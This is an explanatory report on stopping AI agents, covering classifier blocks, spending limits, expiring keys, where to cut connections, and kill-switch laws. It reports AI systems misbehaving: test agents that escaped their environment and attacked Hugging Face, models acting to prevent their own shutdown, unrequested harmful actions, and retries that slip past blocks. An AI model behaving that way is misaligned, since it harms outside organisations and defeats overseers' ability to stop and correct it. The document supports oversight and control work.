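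A blocked agent can look for a safer way to finish the task, so a nuisance activation usually leads to just one retry. In the earlier notation, C is small, which justifies blocking on fairly weak evidence. But retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the block. If each attempt has an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past, the chance that at least one does is 43 per cent after three attempts and 84 per cent after ten. Auto mode therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, as when the agent runs as part of another program, it ends the process.

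The measured miss rate varies greatly with the test:

| Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Actions following deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The last figure comes from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. They gave the agent 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job, and varied how clearly the request specified what to do. The classifier also blocked 19.8 per cent of harmless actions. Another AI model labelled the actions as risky or safe, with some human checking, so some labels may be wrong. Some of the missed actions may have been edits that never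 go through the classifier.

Even so, the result fits Anthropic's own account of the errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A vague instruction such as "clean up the old branches" makes judgements about approval much less reliable.

Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped little in the tester experiment. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have refused about 16. Instead, they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

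Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends manual review when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

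Automatic blocking also means that people check an agent's work less often. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. An operator who returns after an hour has much more to review than one who approved each step.

### Limits that need no judgement

A spending limit can stop an agent without any information about what the agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $200, and a fault makes it order a $150 part every ten seconds. Every order passes the check, and after eight hours the agent has placed 2,880 orders and spent $432,000. A further limit of $1,000 a day would block the seventh order, about a minute after the fault begins. Knight's orders also looked ordinary one at a time, and only the total showed that something was wrong.

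The spending limit has to cover everything that shares the budget. If 50 copies of the agent each have their own $1,000 limit, the possible loss is $50,000. The payment system rather than the agent should enforce the limit, because an agent that keeps its own accounts may miscount.

Time limits and short-lived credentials work in a similar way. An agent needs a password or digital key to reach most outside services. The key can serve as a dead-man's switch if it expires every 15 minutes unless a separate monitor renews it. The agent then loses access if the monitor detects a problem or breaks. As with a trip that acts on loss of power, the drawback is that a faulty monitor will stop useful work. Letting the key expire also cannot stop anything the agent can do without it.

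Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends several such controls:

- Limits on the rate at which an agent uses resources should interrupt tasks that run too long.
- Unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce the agent's permissions.
- In an uncertain situation, the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person by default.
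- Actions with a high impact, such as deleting critical records, should wait for human approval.

The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In tests, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, so the stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Spending limits and expiring keys work without it if the agent cannot change them. An instruction to stop when unsure does depend on the agent's cooperation, although it may still prevent many mistakes.

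Automatically reducing an agent's permissions is often better than stopping it completely. If an agent that normally reads 20 customer records an hour suddenly reads 2,000, a monitor could block it from sending data out but still let it read. The task then stalls without losing work, and a person can restore the permission if there was a good reason for the increase. Designers can set a lower threshold for restricting an agent than for ending its process, because a mistake does less harm.

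Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list runtime assurance and interruptibility as separate principles for managing agents. They are right to separate the two, because a person may fail to use a working stop control. The escalator at Davis station had a working stop button, but nobody pressed it.

### Where to cut the connection

An agent depends on chips, a data centre, a network, an AI model and the software that links the model to its tools. A stop can act on any of them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls these intervention levels. The owner of each level has technical control over its switch and may not be the company that developed the AI. Most levels allow both narrow and broad stops.

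| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre |
| Network | Temporarily block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Access to the model | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Software around the model | Block one agent's tools | Block a whole agent program |

A narrow stop does less damage to other users than a broad one, but it requires more information, because somebody has to know exactly where the agent is running. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and they were not available worldwide again until 1 July.

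Feldgoise and colleagues argue that anyone ordering a stop needs to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action, and how to check that it has worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can establish all of this quickly. This is much harder when an agent has left its test environment without its developer noticing, and several companies may then have to act together.

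Automatic stops avoid some of this delay because their owners connect a trigger to an action in advance. They work best when the stop is narrow. A monitor that automatically disconnected a data centre could interrupt hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the agent, so C would be very large. A broad stop therefore needs either much stronger evidence or a person's approval, even though approval takes time.

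### What carries on after the process ends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Its central advice on stopping agents, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC adds that ending an agent's process may not be enough, so operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the model.

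Each of these steps blocks only some of the ways the activity could continue. Closing the program on one computer leaves any copies on other computers running. Cutting access to the model stops every copy that depends on it, but not an ordinary script that an agent wrote and scheduled to run later. Blocking the network keeps that script from reaching outside systems, but the script can still delete local files. If the agent uses a model that anyone can download, a copy may also be running on a machine the operator does not control.

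Agents can also start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see these chains of agents, and recommend that delegated permissions have an expiry time and a record of who granted them. An operator can then find both the original agent and the agents it started. The NCSC also wants every agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. If ten agents share one password, the operator cannot cut off one without cutting off all ten.

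Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Restoring an earlier version of its software brings back its earlier behaviour but not a file it deleted, though that may be recoverable from a backup. A supplier may refund a payment, but nobody can reliably recall a confidential document once someone outside the organisation has read it. Permission prompts are most useful before actions that are this hard to reverse, because stopping the agent afterwards achieves little.

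Designers can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose an agent sends a wrong message every 30 seconds and the operator notices after ten minutes, when 20 messages have already gone out. If the mail system instead holds each message for 15 minutes before sending it, the operator can still delete all 20. Because the mail system enforces the delay, this works even if the agent has already stopped or crashed. A delay would be unsuitable for urgent messages.

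An agent also needs safe places to pause. If it moves customer records by deleting each one and then writing it to a new database, a stop between the two steps loses the record. Writing the new copy first avoids this, because a stop then leaves only a harmless duplicate. Databases can also treat a group of changes as one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. For longer tasks, the software has to record each completed step. Otherwise, an agent that stopped after paying 60 of 100 invoices might pay those 60 again when it restarts.

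Operators cannot always wait for an agent to reach a safe stopping point. An agent that is sending private data to a stranger should lose its connection at once, even if that leaves a task half-finished. One reasonable design offers both a pause at the next safe point and an immediate cut-off, which takes over if the agent has not paused within a few seconds. This is similar to the controlled stop on factory machinery, but with a deadline added.

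The NCSC also advises organisations to consider running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to supervise. That is sensible, but it doesn't cover what should happen at night. Pulling the plug is an emergency stop that works only once someone notices the problem. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after several incidents in the summer of 2026 that detection after the fact would not be enough.

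### Stopped by the company under attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents in the test reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

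Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it had no control over the agents' processes or the models they used. OpenAI had that control but did not know at first that its agents were responsible. The intrusion might have lasted much longer at a company with weaker defences. The case is a strong argument for monitoring at the source, where a test environment can cut off an agent that makes an unexpected outside connection before anyone knows what the agent is doing.

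Better identification would also have helped. The NCSC suggests that organisations use internet addresses that others can look up and add identifying information to their agents' outgoing messages, so that recipients know whom to call. This would shorten the search for the responsible organisation only when the agent's traffic carries that information.

Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents in the response. Automatic defence has risks too, because wrongly cutting a connection can break the defender's own services. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon recommends automating the lowest-risk defensive actions, many of which only advise a person. That is cautious advice for a defender facing hundreds of agents at once, and Chismon warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up with automated attacks unless defenders change their approach.

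The Hugging Face case was not the only one. By October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez looked for cases in which AI systems were stopped in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms from AI. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

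In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 were court orders, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical stops inside the system, the kind that can act without a person.

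The 80 per cent figure describes reported failures, so it does not mean that automatic stops rarely work, and nobody can use it to estimate how often AI systems in general go unstopped. If a protective layer prevents the harm completely, there is usually nothing to report, so the incident is less likely to enter the database. A list of F-16 crashes would likewise leave out the aircraft that Auto-GCAS saved.

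The more useful question is what was missing. Perez did not classify any incident as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power but did not. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use, and in 126, the technology itself was missing. Perez's figures can also be divided by how independently the system acted:

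| How the system acted | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not as an agent, for example by only producing output | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assisted a human decision | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez emphasises missing authority, which is the main failure in the first row. In the last row, the most common failure was that nobody used an existing stop, which happened in 47 of the 82 unstopped incidents (57 per cent). New legal powers would do little in those cases unless they also led someone to act. An automatic trigger might help, but only if a sensor or monitor could have recognised the danger.

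Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason also varied with the kind of harm. Authority was missing in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm, 90 per cent of societal harm and 83 per cent of harm from false or damaging information. For physical harm the figure was only 20 per cent, and the remaining cases lacked the technology. These percentages depend partly on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader who thinks that platforms cannot reliably detect such content would count many of those cases as technical gaps instead.

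The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60 per cent. Perez re-examined 24 cases where the labels had matched, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and changed five. The labels matched less often for how independently a system acted than for what had stopped it, so the rows of the table are less reliable than the totals.

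Despite its size, the study provides limited evidence about today's AI agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted with little supervision, and many of those systems were vehicles or robots. Of the 30 that lacked the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents.

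## What do laws and standards require?

In just over half of the unstopped incidents that Perez classified, the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. Laws could supply that authority, but Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. None of the forty fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may run again.

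The table compares two laws with two American proposals. One proposal is a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The other is a set of recommendations to California's legislature, which the state announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

| Rule | Who may order a stop | Trigger | Automatic stop required? | Restart |
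|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Left to that person | No | No rule |
| South Korea's informatization act | The head of a central government agency | Urgent danger to life or health | No | No rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No | No rule |
| California (recommendations) | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Companies would write their own shutdown protocols | The state lifts the order once the danger has passed |

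### A button for the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run an electricity grid. Providers must design these systems so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system chooses the overseer, who must have the training and authority for the job.

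The stop button in Article 14 is an emergency stop in the machinery engineer's sense, and it depends on someone noticing the danger. The article does not specify what should prompt the overseer to press it, or what counts as a safe state for a given system. Article 26 is firmer, requiring an organisation to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The act comes closest to automatic intervention in Article 15, which allows but does not require designers to use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust.

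Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy. British train drivers knew what the warning horn meant, but more than half of those surveyed had cancelled it automatically at least once.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the schedule for several of them. Article 14, which contains the best-known stop-button requirement in AI law, is not yet binding. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

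South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" of an intelligent information service to prevent urgent danger to life or health. The developer or provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. That exception could matter a great deal, because the company and the agency may disagree about what counts as a good reason while the danger continues.

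### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the department would get no direct access to its servers.

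The bill covers AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to outsiders, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. A model that a company keeps entirely for its own use therefore seems to fall outside the bill, however capable it is, although the department could change the definition by rule.

An order requires a "covered incident", which means one of these events:

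- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

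The first, third and fourth can happen before anyone is hurt, so the government would not always have to wait for harm. But it could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, not on strong evidence that one was about to happen. The Attorney General could still go to court over an expected violation of the act.

All four exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer should not face a shutdown order for finding it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a structured test when they reached the open internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still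 applied. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why it does not settle the question.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action must be proportionate, and it could be as narrow as suspending one account. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would check.

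The order stays in force while the company contests it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill deals with preservation and, in part, with coordination, but it has no test for when the system may run again, so a company that complied fully and fixed the fault could still have no defined way to get the order lifted.

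The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to refuse. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue. The threat of a court injunction would probably matter more to the largest developers than the fine.

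The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. Feldgoise and colleagues mention two other bills that would require kill switches, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### California's order and what followed

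On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to California law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order did not mandate a kill switch, although some headlines reported that it did. The ideas they had to consider included a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep verifying, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Newsom acknowledged that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to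 be able to shut them down completely.

The resulting report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. Developers would be responsible first for containing a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state's power is for cases where they refuse. Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that they would prepare with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

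This design is better than the federal bill's in one respect, because a stop that nobody tests may fail unnoticed, as the automatic shutdown system at the Salem nuclear plant did.

The trigger also differs, because California could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, before any incident occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, but developers could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

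An order that ends when the danger passes resembles an unlatched trip. California's lawmakers could instead require an investigation before a restart, as the American nuclear regulator did for reactors after the Salem failure. They return on 7 December 2026, and the state has no such power until they pass legislation.

### A stop without a stop law

The American government has already stopped two leading models without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted.

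The government cited national-security powers and used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It did not publish the directive, and Perez describes its legal basis as unstated. An executive order signed a week earlier could not have been that basis, because its text expressly did not authorise any mandatory approval of new models.

Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could act quickly because it controls access to its own models and chose to comply, even though it disputed the reasons. The episode doesn't show how long a shutdown would take if a company refused.

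Anthropic could not single out foreign users, the order's target, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Mythos 5 had been available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. They temporarily lost a defensive tool that the government had wanted them to have.

According to Perez, the government said it acted because someone had shown a way around the safeguards, but it published no specific evidence of a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the stop prevented an attack or was a false alarm.

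Access was restored in stages. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass. Perez points out that current stop provisions almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return. The staging made the restart depend on fixing the problem that had prompted the stop. But no published rule set out beforehand what Anthropic had to show, so another company in the same position could not plan for it.

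The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised this stop. It mostly covers what an AI system does by itself or the harm it causes, and a user getting round the safeguards is neither. The act would not necessarily have protected Anthropic, however, because it would leave the export-control powers in place. A stop law can restrain the government only if it also limits the other powers the government could use to the same effect.

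### Should governments have this power?

Anthropic contested the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted this done under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Even people who distrust the government have good reason to support such legislation, because officials who lack a suitable power may use one designed for something else.

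Companies also have weaker reasons to stop a model than the public does. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm, of which its developer would have to pay $200 million. Stopping it would cost the developer $30 million and its customers $40 million. The developer's expected loss from continuing is $10 million, which is less than the $30 million cost of stopping, so it carries on. For everyone combined, the expected loss is $100 million and stopping costs $70 million, so the model should stop. Owners of Spanish power plants had the opposite incentive, to disconnect too early, because doing so protected their equipment at everyone else's expense.

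A government may stop a model that should keep running. In the same calculation, if stopping the model cost customers $100 million, the total cost would be $130 million and the model should keep running. An official who expects blame for a catastrophe but not for the disruption may stop it anyway. A broad stop costs more as more businesses and public services depend on a few models. The federal bill would therefore have regulators consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of partial measures, such as moving a service to an earlier version of the model. That move would help only if the earlier version were ready to take over.

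A government might also misuse the switch to threaten a company whose views it dislikes, or attackers might try to trigger it. Attackers have already reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, so a shutdown mechanism needs at least as much protection as the system it guards. Leaving each company in control of its own switch, as the federal bill does, makes it less likely that one attack will hit every developer, but it does little to prevent political pressure. The evidence standard and quick access to a court matter most for preventing that pressure, and California's proposal is stronger on both.

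NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports President Trump's objection that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails would help China. The June directive supports his first claim, since the government did stop the models. But nobody outside the government could tell which power applied, which is a weakness of relying on existing powers. The argument about China is stronger against long or frequent stops than against a power reserved for emergencies.

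The hardest limit is technical, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The California report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, a downloadable one may have it within a year. In that case, an order to the first developer would only have delayed the danger. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair the systems at risk.

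Perez would extend the power to infrastructure, so that a government could order data centres or network operators to act when the developer can't. He would also require a working stop at each point where somebody can halt an agent. Officials could order a data centre to stop a downloaded model that its developer can't reach, but only if they knew where the model was running. Such an order might also cut off unrelated customers. Perez therefore combines these duties with preparations in case a stop fails.

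### Laws that require the machine to act

Older safety rules often require systems to act without operator input, a requirement the AI laws leave out. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to start a manoeuvre by itself if the driver doesn't respond, and the American braking standard will require cars to brake by themselves. Since 2011, American stockbrokers have had to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. In each case, the regulator concluded that a person with a working control would sometimes use it too late or not at all.

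Early railway law, like AI law now, required that a person have the means to stop the system but left the decision to that person. In 1893, Congress required trains to have continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed from the locomotive. Almost three decades later, in 1922, the federal regulator ordered 49 railroads to equip parts of their networks with devices that could stop or control a train automatically.

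AI regulators have a reason to be slower than car regulators to require automatic action. A rule for automatic braking can specify a speed, an obstacle and a permitted result, and a laboratory can test whether a car complies. There is no agreed way to measure "loss of control" and no sensor for an AI system's hidden intentions. A law that required a model to shut down whenever a monitor flagged either one would cause many needless shutdowns, each affecting many users.

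The Singapore Consensus favours neither approach. It lists interruptibility as the eighth of ten principles for managing AI agents, next to runtime assurance and separate from human oversight. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the wider project, and leading developers supplied information about their practices. The principles are not binding. Bengio and colleagues also note that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, so a rule that covers only one of these groups will leave gaps.

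Legislators could still require automatic stops based on easily measured things, such as an agent's spending, the number of records it reads or an unexpected connection from a test environment. These stops would be narrow, so a mistaken one would do little harm. They would also cover the first minutes and hours of an incident, when an outside order is unlikely to arrive. The federal bill would give developers 15 days to report a covered incident. California's report would cut the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, and OpenAI took four days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.
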